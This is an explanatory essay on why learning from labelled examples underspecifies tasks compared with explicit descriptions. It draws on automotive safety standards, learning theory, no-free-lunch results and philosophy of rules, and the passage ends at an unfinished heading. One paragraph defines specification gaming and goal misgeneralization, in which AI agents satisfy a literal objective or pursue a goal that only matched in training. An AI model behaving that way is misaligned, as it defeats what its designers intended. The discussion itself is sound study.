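# Why machine learning underspecifies tasks: learning from examples compared with learning from explicit descriptions

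## Programs, descriptions and examples as ways to set a task

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a procedure from data, instead of a person writing it as in ordinary programming. The most familiar form uses labelled examples, each pairing an input with the output wanted for it. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the ones given, and people then use the model on inputs that nobody labelled. Researchers call a task underspecified when the information supplied is consistent with several rules that give different outputs on inputs that matter. A "rule" here is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained model has learned, whether or not anyone could write it out.

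Suppose a car must brake for people in its path. An engineer can write a program that specifies each step: read the distance and closing speed from the radar, divide the distance by the speed, and brake if the result is under four seconds. The engineer can instead give an explicit description, a general statement of what the system should do, even on inputs it has never been shown, such as "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". A third option is to collect thousands of road photographs, have people draw a box around every pedestrian, and train a model on the labeled photographs.

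The radar program is easy to write, but it gives the same answer for a person and for a traffic cone. To tell them apart, somebody has to define "pedestrian", which is hard. The ML Certification Workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster has "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads to "human" and then to further terms, none of which can be checked against a camera image. The workgroup concedes that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters more here because the concept is so far removed from the data, a grid of pixels.

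People can recognise pedestrians without a definition, and labelled examples make use of that ability. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, call this programming by example and consider it perhaps the greatest strength of machine learning, because it produces working models for tasks where no adequate algorithm exists. They add that tasks set this way are typically underspecified.

Examples leave open both how to do a task and part of what to do. A set of example photographs, for instance, does not specify the wanted output on photographs outside the set. The common summary that examples convey what to do and leave out how is therefore only half right. Descriptions also leave the method open: "detect obstacles within 10 meters" permits lidar or radar and any signal processing that works. A difference in method affects behaviour only where it produces a different output. Two detectors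 that scan a photograph in different orders but return the same answer on every possible photograph may differ in speed and in how easily an engineer can inspect them, but they are equivalent for the people on the road.

### The argument in steps

1. A set of labelled examples fixes the wanted output on finitely many inputs, here the photographs in the set.
2. Many rules return exactly those outputs. A detector that responds to human bodies fits the photographs, and so does one that responds to tall upright shapes near the road, if everybody in the photographs happened to be standing and no post or sign happened to stand beside them.
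3. These rules give different outputs on other photographs, for instance of a person in a wheelchair, or of a post.
4. Training ends with one of the rules, for reasons that the designer never stated and may not know.
5. The model's behaviour on other photographs can therefore surprise the designer, even when it fits every example perfectly.

A rule $f$ fits the examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ when $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every $i$. This condition doesn't constrain $f$ at an input $x^*$ outside the list, so one can change $f(x^*)$ without affecting the fit. Steps 1 to 3 are close to arithmetic. Step 5 is deliberately weak. It states only that the surprise can occur, and how often it does and how bad it is depend almost entirely on step 4.

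Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. A learning method needs such a preference, because without one it would have no basis for an output on a new photograph. Enni and Assent locate inductive bias in two design choices, the type of model and the objective that training uses to rank settings of the model's numbers. Both choices express expectations about patterns in general. A convolutional network, for example, builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, which suits objects whose parts lie close together. Such expectations can be wrong. Researchers had assumed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, learn to combine increasingly complex shapes, but experiments revealed a preference for texture.

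In the same account, the search algorithm affects how efficiently training finds a good model and implies no behaviour of its own, although Enni and Assent concede that two algorithms may produce models of different quality. That division seems too simple for large networks, where some of what happens in step 4 is due to chance. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that the usual algorithms improve a network by local adjustments and can end at any of several solutions, so two training runs on the same data may give different results. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) reports that small changes to training produced models that varied substantially on properties that matter in real use.

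Even so, a good inductive bias and varied examples might together leave few bad rules that fit the examples. Enni and Assent describe the ideal as training data diverse enough to eliminate every model except the ones that work as intended. The step-by-step argument shows that a perfect fit to the examples is no evidence of having reached this ideal, but it does not show that the ideal is unreachable.

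Engineers usually check a trained model with a held-out test. They set aside some of the examples before training, then count the model's errors on them afterwards. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training photographs. But the photographs set aside come from the same source as the rest. If no wheelchair user passed the camera during filming, there is none in the test either, and the detector of bodies and the detector of upright shapes get the same score. They give different results in use, under what researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met later. For example, a model may be trained on footage from the country and used in town, or trained on daytime footage and used at night.

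The examples so far are supervised learning, because every photograph has a label. Labels cost money, so a carmaker may have a vast store of film with boxes drawn on only a few thousand frames. Semi-supervised learning uses the few labelled examples together with the many unlabelled inputs. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. A program might sort the frames into groups by likeness, but somebody would still have to check whether any group corresponds to pedestrians. In self-supervised learning, as Song notes in *Machine Learning in Security*, the labels can be generated automatically. For example, a program can hide a patch of each frame and train the model to fill it in. Those labels are correct, but they are for a different task. When step 1 fixes fewer of the wanted outputs, more rules pass step 2, at least on the face of it. Unlabelled film does carry information about which scenes occur,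 and how well that information is used depends on the inductive bias.

### Missing information and wrong information

A detector may also fail because the designer chose the wrong objective or labels, so that even fitting them perfectly would not produce what was wanted. This is called misspecification. It is easy to confuse with underspecification, and the example of the wheelchair user helps to distinguish the two.

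If wheelchair users appear in the photographs but the annotators, following the dictionary, draw boxes only around people on foot, a detector that finds everybody scores worse in training, and the task is misspecified. The task is underspecified if no wheelchair user appears in any photograph, because every label is then correct and a detector that finds everybody scores the same as one that finds only people on foot. The designer can distinguish the two problems by asking whether the intended rule would score as well in training as any other rule. Misspecification requires correcting the wrong labels, since collecting more under the same instructions only reinforces the mistake. To resolve underspecification, the designer needs new information, either photographs on which the tied rules disagree or a statement in words that excludes one of them.

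DeepMind's safety blog makes the same separation in general terms, using three levels of specification. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is the hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The design specification is the stand-in built into the system, for example, a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot is observed to do. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, remarked that gaps between the ideal and revealed specifications also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software, and that learning just adds new ways to produce them.

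In these terms, misspecification is a conflict between the ideal and design specifications. In underspecification, the design specification agrees with the ideal but is incomplete, so several different revealed specifications are compatible with it. Work on artificial agents makes a similar distinction. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. DeepMind (2022) contrasts this with goal misgeneralization, where an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. This can happen even when the specification is correct.

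The distinction between missing and wrong information is not always sharp. Rudner and Toner treat "misclassify the fewest training images" as a proxy for "classify any image correctly", and on that reading even flawless labels amount to an imperfect design, because the list of images is finite. Whether a case counts as missing or wrong information then depends on whether one takes the design specification to be a score on the list or the general task that the list illustrates. In another of their examples, Amazon's engineers trained a hiring tool on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". That is a case of wrong information on either reading, because an even-handed rule would have matched the labels less well.

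### Whether a training set can replace a specification

The difference between examples and descriptions matters in practice for car safety, because developers have to convince an assessor that their software is acceptably safe. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers write complete safety requirements and check each stage of the design against the previous one. A model trained on photographs is built without such requirements, and Salay and Czarnecki deny that the photographs can replace them.

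Their main reason, given in step 1, is that a training set is necessarily incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the car will meet. Dangerous situations are rarer than ordinary ones, so the data tends to include few of them, and road conditions drift away from those in the film. A specification is valuable because it constrains a potentially infinite set of cases at once. They also reject the idea that training is a kind of verification. Training pushes the model towards agreement with the training set, so that agreement is not independent evidence that the model is correct.

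Salay and Czarnecki computed what share of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods remains applicable when a specification is missing or a model is unreadable, counting highly recommended methods double. Without a specification, about half remain (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing), even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, the share is 0.97 for testing but 0.26 for verification. These figures measure how badly a standard written for hand-written code fits a trained model, not how much danger the model adds on the road. Salay and Czarnecki also concede that someone inspecting a pedestrian detector can spot bad logic without a specification, because every human being is an expert on pedestrians.

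Nor do they demand the impossible. They propose a gate at the start of development: if engineers can specify a requirement completely, they should program it. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes, and since every pedestrian is an obstacle, it may do for a car that only has to avoid people. It will not do for a car that must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which of them is the person. For requirements that fail the gate they ask for the strongest partial specification available, alongside written requirements for the data. In general form this is a pair of conditions on the rule $F$,

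$$\forall I:\; I \models pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \models post,$$

that is, whenever an input $I$ meets the first condition, the input and its output together must meet the second. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial one may allow more.

A partial specification for a pedestrian detector can include a sufficient condition (anything standing that has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is a pedestrian) and a necessary one (a pedestrian is under 8 feet tall). It can also include invariances, which are changes to the input that must not change the output. These are written $F(g(I)) = F(I)$, where $g$ might shift the image $I$ one pixel to the right. Each of these statements excludes rules that could fit the whole training set. Engineers can use them to select data, guide training, check the finished model or filter its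 outputs while the car is driving.

These conditions are less solid than they look, however. The height limit was 9 feet in the 2017 paper by Salay and colleagues. And a condition that mentions legs and torsos doesn't remove the difficulty, since nobody can define a leg in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. It is the same regress as in a dictionary, which defines words using other words. They suggest getting around it with a flexible wire-frame model of the body, but that model is also trained partly from examples.

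Engineers in aviation and other certified industries treat the dataset as a form of specification. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) regards a dataset as, to some extent, an enumerated version of the specification. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* goes further, stating that the dataset has to count as part of the specification and in some cases may be the only way to specify the function. The disagreement with Salay and Czarnecki is smaller than it sounds, because *Ensuring Dataset Quality* also requires developers to validate every input–output pair against the specification before training, which presupposes a specification that exists apart from the pairs. A finite list of examples also leaves the correct output unspecified for any input not on the list.

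*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), asks for both written requirements and example data. They grant that developers often see the requirements as implicit in the data, and that this vagueness is part of the appeal of machine learning, but they find it unacceptable for rare events such as accidents. The guidance therefore says that developers "shall" define written safety requirements for the model. In its pedestrian example, the requirement for the whole system is that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify people on or near the crossing in their correct position. From this, developers derive measurable requirements for the model. For example, no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian, and the model must detect people with an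 accuracy of at least 0.93 and irrespective of their pose. They then set requirements for the data, such as samples from all times of day and under street lighting as well as sun. They keep the verification data separate from the data used in development.

A written requirement of this kind works largely through examples, by determining which ones to collect and what counts as passing. It can also be underspecified. If the test includes few wheelchair users, two detectors may both reach 93% even though one misses people at random and the other misses every wheelchair user. The clause about pose rules out the second detector, and engineers can only test that clause with pictures of people in those poses.

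In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) carried out the AMLAS process for an emergency-braking system in a simulator. Their detector has to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres, and locate them to within 50 centimetres. A table links most of the requirements to requirements on the data. Hand-written rules reject absurd detections by the trained model, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, and an anomaly detector checks for images unlike those in the training data. The driving conditions are very easy, with a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, and never more than one pedestrian.

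Even there, the wording had to be narrowed from "irrespective of their pose" in AMLAS to upright poses only in SMIRK, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. On a plain reading, that excludes the wheelchair user again, but an assessor can find the exclusion in the text and object to it. Gaps in the examples are harder to see. Another requirement covers pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but the simulator's catalogue, as Borg and colleagues list it, included men, women, young boys and male road workers, and no girls.

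## What theory says about how far examples fix a rule

For a small task, we can count the rules that a set of examples leaves open. Suppose each input has ten yes/no features and the desired output is also yes or no. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. A rule can give either output for each input, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules.

### The rules that survive the examples

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of examples. Mitchell called this set of rules the version space. Each new example removes the rules that contradict it. The version space is usually too large to write out, so the method can store only its most specific and most general rules. Mitchell discussed the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

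In the ten-feature task, the sentence "answer with feature 3" leaves one rule, whereas each newly labelled input only halves the version space. After 900 distinct inputs have been labelled (88% of all possible inputs), 124 remain unlabelled, and $2^{124}$ rules (about $2 \times 10^{37}$) still agree with every example.

The halving does not help predict the labels of the 124 unlabelled inputs. For each of them, exactly half of the surviving rules output yes and half output no, just as before the first example, so a vote among the rules always ties.

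In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell drew the general conclusion that a learner needs an inductive bias to choose among rules that fit the examples equally well. The bias may exclude some rules beforehand or rank them by something besides fit.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran a smaller version of this task, with seven features and therefore 128 inputs. They labelled 64 of the inputs, which left $2^{64}$ rules consistent with those labels. A learner that picked one of these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

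A vague description combined with ten examples is very likely to identify the rule here, while 900 examples alone are not enough. The description "the output always copies one of the features" leaves only ten possible rules before any examples are labelled. If the example inputs are random, each of the nine wrong features has an even chance of agreeing with any one example, so after ten examples the chance that any wrong feature still fits them all is below 1%.

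The comparison somewhat favours descriptions, though, because the target rule had a short one and most rules don't. There are about $2^{476}$ texts of up to 100 characters in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so at most one in $2^{548}$ of the rules on ten features can have a description that short, whatever the language. Nearly all the others have no description much shorter than a table of all 1,024 answers, which is a complete set of labelled examples. Descriptions therefore have an advantage only for rules that some language can express briefly. Many of the rules people want are like that, but "pedestrian", as a rule about pixels, seems not to be.

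### Two sensors that always agree

A count of $10^{37}$ might suggest that the trouble comes from admitting absurd rules, and that a modest family of rules would cure it. A linear model with two weights is about as modest as a model can be:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

Suppose a linear model takes two measurements of a car's distance to an obstacle, $x_1$ from radar and $x_2$ from lidar, and outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The target output is $x_1$. Both sensors work throughout training, so $x_1 = x_2$ and the model outputs $(w_1 + w_2)\,x_1$. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ therefore fits the training data perfectly.

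Then the lidar fails and returns 0. The output is now $w_1 x_1$, and for an obstacle at 40 metres it depends on which of the perfect models the training produced:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Training error | Output at 40 m after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 m |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 20 m |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 m |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 80 m |

The model in the last row is probably the most dangerous, because it puts the obstacle at twice its real distance.

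A million examples with $x_1 = x_2$ leave the same line of solutions, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, as a single one. Either the sentence "return the radar reading" or one example in which the readings differ is enough to fix the weights. If the example has $x_1 = a$ and $x_2 = b$, then $w_1 a + w_2 b = a$. Combined with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, this gives $w_1(a - b) = a - b$, and so $w_1 = 1$.

What selects a point on the line is the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual one, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Since the two inputs are equal, both weights receive the same change at every step, and the difference between them stays what it was at the start. From starting weights $u_1$ and $u_2$, training ends at

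$$w_1 = \frac{1 + u_1 - u_2}{2}.$$

Starting both weights at zero gives an even split between them. Neural networks normally start with random weights, so how the car behaves when its lidar breaks depends on those random numbers.

Real sensors never agree exactly, and their small disagreements carry the missing information. But gradient descent moves the weights along the undecided direction at a speed proportional to the mean squared disagreement. If the sensors nearly always agree, a training run of ordinary length can end long before the weights have moved far enough in that direction.

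### No free lunch, and grue

Wolpert (1996) proved the best known of the "no free lunch" theorems in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other outside the training set on equally many targets. This seems to rule out an answer to which bias a learner should have.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a small example in which a learner has to predict which kinds of oatmeal are tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. The learner has labels for six of them, and the other two can be labeled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is right on both in one of the four cases, right on one in two cases, and wrong on both in the remaining case. Every learner's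 average error over the four cases is therefore one half. By the same reasoning, every learner in the ten-feature task averages 62 correct answers out of 124.

Wolpert's theorem also covers methods for choosing between learning algorithms. Researchers commonly use cross-validation, in which they compare algorithms on examples held out from training and keep the one that does best. The theorem implies that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst, does better than cross-validation on as many targets as it does worse.

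The theorem's result depends on averaging over every way of labelling the unseen inputs with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early criticism by Rao and colleagues, who called this the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that no algorithm learns better than another in such a universe.

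Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform average over problems a tool for proving other results, and he has never claimed that problems in the universe are distributed uniformly. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is used on, and that distribution can be uneven without favouring the algorithm. He therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever recommends the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it on Wolpert, because he needs the uniform distribution to conclude that all algorithms are equivalent. They also doubt that the universe has an objective distribution over learning problems.

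They do accept a weaker theorem that doesn't rely on averaging. For every method that derives a rule from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This shows that a learner's success depends partly on something other than the examples, but neither this theorem nor the no-free-lunch theorems show how often real learners fail.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in 1954. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

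Goodman argued that "grue" seems like a contrived word with a date hidden in it only because we start with "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen, so "green" would seem to them to have the hidden date. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the riddle as a problem of description rather than justification, because even if we were guaranteed that past patterns continue, we would not know which of the many past patterns to continue. Goodman himself proposed trusting the words that people had already used in successful predictions.

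In the ten-feature task, the equivalent of grue is the rule "answer with feature 3 on the 900 labelled inputs and with its opposite on the other 124". Almost everyone would reject this rule, but it fits every labelled example, so the reason to reject it has to come from the vocabulary the learner uses to compare rules.

### A guarantee for a list fixed in advance

Learning theory explains much about how far examples fix a rule. Suppose the designer chooses a list $H$ of candidate rules before seeing any data, and the right rule is on the list. The designer then draws $m$ labelled examples independently from the same source of inputs the model will meet in use. A rule counts as bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from that source.

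A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$, and with all $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The list contains at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all the examples is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is in turn at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This chance is no more than $\delta$ as soon as

$$m \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

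*Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from 2009, credits this way of analysing learning to Valiant (1984). It also notes that the result holds for any algorithm that returns a rule from the list that is consistent with the examples, no matter how the algorithm chooses among the consistent rules.

If a list has $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, then $\ln|H| = 13.86$ and $\ln 100 = 4.61$, and multiplying their sum by 100 gives 1,847 examples. With 99% confidence, every rule on the list that fits all of these examples errs on at most 1% of new cases. This holds even though the examples may be a tiny share of the possible inputs and several rules may fit them.

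The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the list, which is why so few are enough. But the list must still be small compared with the set of all possible rules. If $H$ contains all $2^{1024}$ rules on ten features, the formula requires 71,439 examples, about 70 for every possible input, and a lookup table would work just as well. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) connects this with Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Every rule on a small list can be given a short name, so the formula comes close to a mathematical reason for preferring rules with short descriptions. A partial specification, such as the height limit on pedestrians, likewise reduces the number of examples needed by shortening the list.

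The guarantee and the no-free-lunch theorem are both correct. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the number of examples needed depends only on the list, whatever the true source of the data. But the list is itself a bias that the designer had to supply. At most $2^{20}$ of the $2^{1024}$ targets in the ten-feature task are on the list, so they barely affect Wolpert's average. Wolpert adds that such guarantees usually measure error over all inputs, including those seen in training, whereas his theorem concerns only unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a learning method can be justified relative to the list it works with, and that it is a mistake to demand more.

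Dropping the assumption that the right rule is on the list raises the number of examples required. For this case the lecture notes give $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2|H|/\delta)$, or about 383,000 examples with the same numbers. These ensure only that the chosen rule is at most one percentage point worse than the best rule on the list, which may itself be bad. In both formulas $m$ counts labelled examples, and unlabelled ones can reduce it only under further assumptions about how inputs and labels are related.

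The guarantee limits the overall error rate but not where the errors fall. Suppose that wheelchair users appear in 0.5% of the frames. A detector that misses all of them and is otherwise perfect has an error rate of 0.5%, which is within the guaranteed 1%. Random sampling offers some protection, because about nine of the 1,847 frames will show wheelchair users, and a detector that fits all the examples must be right on those nine. It may still be wrong on every other frame that shows them. For wheelchair users alone, with $m = 9$, the formula gives an error rate of at most 205%, which guarantees nothing. A guarantee of 1% for them takes 1,847 frames that show them, and random filming would need about 369,000 frames to supply those. If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of cases, there is roughly a one in six chance that none of the 1,847 frames contains it.

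The other gap is that the theory assumes the training data and the data a model is used on come from the same source. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) lists violations of this assumption among the recurring problems of machine-learning research. It also reports that models have higher error rates on inputs that are underrepresented in the training data, and that plain random sampling can underrepresent small groups.

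If the distribution of inputs shifts but no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. No such bound holds for inputs that the training source never produced. In the two-sensor example, the weights $(2, -1)$ have an error rate of zero on the training source, so they satisfy every guarantee of this kind, but they give twice the true distance to the obstacle when the lidar fails.

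### Simple rules in an orderly world

Modern neural networks do not seem to work from a short list. Many can fit completely random labels, so the list of rules they can express is enormous, and the formula above has nothing useful to offer about them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already covers this case. Instead of a list, the designer assigns each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. If $\hat{R}(h)$ is the rule's error rate on $n$ examples and $R(h)$ its error rate on new cases from the same source, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

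$$R(h) \;\leq\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This allows every rule but penalizes some more than others. If the weight halves with each extra bit in a rule's shortest description, the penalty is roughly the length of that description, and the size of a compressed model file is an upper limit on that length. A model that compresses to one megabyte needs about 277 million examples to bring the square root down to 10%. Wilson cites bounds of this type that are informative even for models with billions of parameters, because trained networks often compress to a small fraction of their nominal size.

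He calls the underlying idea a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with polynomials. A fifteenth-order polynomial can pass through almost any small set of points. But if each term carries a penalty that grows with its order, the fitted curve is a straight line when the data lie on one, and higher-order terms come in only when they are needed to fit the data.

There is good evidence for both parts of the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, that real learners favour simple rules and that most targets in the world are simple. Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed on seven features. The probability of a rule fell exponentially with the length of its description. The number of rules grows exponentially with that length, so in a network with ordinary settings the two effects roughly cancelled, and simple rules as a group were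 about as probable as complex ones. With a different setting for the random weights, the preference for simplicity was weaker. The simplest rules were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average rule, but this was too little to offset the number of complex ones. After training, the network with the weaker preference made many more errors on simple targets, and both networks did badly on very complex ones.

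In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary real-world datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays as images, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Bounds based on compression accounted for most of these networks' accuracy, although the tables have no spatial structure. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured number sequences that a short formula can generate.

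*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms do beat others on average if simple targets are given more weight, rather than all targets being weighted equally. The best of these algorithms are computable only in the limit. Wolpert dismisses work of this kind as assuming a particular distribution and then finding that it favours particular algorithms. He is right that no proof can remove the assumption, and Hume would have agreed. But the assumption has held up on very different kinds of datasets, so an engineer predicting results on the next one has less reason to worry.

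A preference for simplicity resolves underspecification only if the intended rule is the simplest of all the rules that fit the examples, or near enough to the simplest that its rivals give the same answers in use. "Answer with feature 3" meets this condition after 900 examples, and the $10^{37}$ other rules that still fit are then harmless, because almost all of them are extremely complicated. The two-sensor case doesn't meet it, because "return the radar reading" and "return the lidar reading" are equally simple, so a general preference for simplicity can't decide between them. For the pedestrian detector, the preference may well favor the wrong rule, since "tall upright shape" is plausibly simpler than "human body". Mingard and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale, where the network with the stronger preference for simplicity usually learned a rule simpler than the target.

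Adding a few examples that contradict the simpler rule may not make a learner abandon it either. A learner that selects the shortest description can keep "tall upright shape" and add a list of exceptions. If, for illustration, the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and each exception takes 20, the simpler rule with its exceptions remains shorter until there are fifty of them. A handful of corrective photographs can therefore leave a model's behaviour on new photographs largely unchanged.

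The grue problem applies here too, because how simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. A rule's description length is the length of the shortest program for it in some fixed programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a huge dataset but can easily reverse the order of two short rules. For a network, the architecture and training procedure play the role of the language, and its order of simplicity need not match a person's. Experiments are needed to find out which rules networks prefer in practice.

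Goldblum and colleagues note that the existence of problems a learner cannot learn is a separate issue from its failure on shifted or adversarial inputs. Their argument addresses the first issue. It explains why a model that fits its examples usually does well on a held-out test, but it gives much less reason to expect the model to do well on a road where the lidar is broken.

### Descriptions have to be interpreted too

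"Answer with feature 3" leaves a single possible rule only if the reader understands the sentence as its writer meant it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil can also take the words of the new explanation in an unexpected way.

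Saul Kripke sharpened the example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines "quus" as a function that gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past sums fit both functions, so they don't show which one the person meant by "plus", or whether 68 + 57 should come to 125 or 5. Saying that the person was following the rule for addition doesn't help, because the same doubt applies to the words of that rule. The problem has the same form as grue, but it concerns meanings instead of emeralds.

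If the argument works, a description does not differ in principle from a set of examples. Readers learned their words from a finite number of uses, and infinitely many meanings fit those uses. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, we are left with only a community whose members in fact keep using words in the same way and correct those who don't. Philosophers dispute both the reading and the argument. But the practical conclusion is fairly modest. A short sentence can exclude $2^{1024} - 1$ rules because the reader already has nearly all of the necessary information, in the form of a shared language and shared habits.

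Ordinary descriptions fail in more mundane ways. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car driven for pleasure, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car or roller skates. Hart argued that such doubts remain however carefully a rule is drafted, because nobody can foresee every case. He called this the open texture of rules. A specification that mentions pedestrians likewise covers some people clearly but leaves it uncertain whether, say, a child on a scooter counts. The gap is then in the description itself, and two competent readers may fill it differently.

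Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, observed that a learner with a fixed language may be unable to describe a new concept, and so unable to learn it. Neither better examples nor a better description would help such a learner. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed letting the program extend its language, which requires a further bias about which extensions are plausible.

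Examples are a good check on whether a reader has understood a description when the reader's interpretation and the designer's often disagree. If a designer who counts from one writes "feature 3", a programmer who counts from zero will use the fourth feature instead. Each interpretation gives exactly one rule, and the two rules disagree on half of all inputs, so ten random examples would expose the misunderstanding 1,023 times out of 1,024. Ten daytime photographs would not expose a misunderstanding if the reader's idea of a pedestrian differs from the designer's only at night.

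## Experiments that train the same model many times

In the two-sensor example, random starting weights determined what the car did when its lidar broke. Researchers can test for such effects by training a model many times with the same data, architecture and code. They change only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The seed typically sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, both unrelated to the task.

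Researchers then compare the trained models on a held-out test and on stress tests. A stress test checks one requirement that the held-out test doesn't cover, such as accuracy on blurred photographs. If the models score the same on the held-out test but their scores differ on the stress test, the training examples did not settle that requirement, since they produced some models that meet it and some that don't.

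D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and ran this experiment in several fields. The Google Research article mentioned earlier summarizes their paper. They call a pipeline, the whole procedure for training and checking a model, underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This definition is slightly broader than the one used so far, because the tied models may still agree on every input that matters. The stress tests check whether the models agree on those inputs.

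A simulated epidemic in the same paper is about the smallest case. The forecasting model has two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ for which that person stays infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts reveal only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$, and it fits $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ just as well. The share of the population infected at the peak is

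$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent from different starting values of $D$ and got widely different forecasts from the same early data.

They also explain how to distinguish this from a different failure. One classifier of skin lesions relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink predicted the labels, so any model with the best possible score had to use it, and we would expect retraining to reproduce the defect. When runs differ from each other, this second kind of failure can't be the whole explanation.

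### Fifty copies of an image classifier

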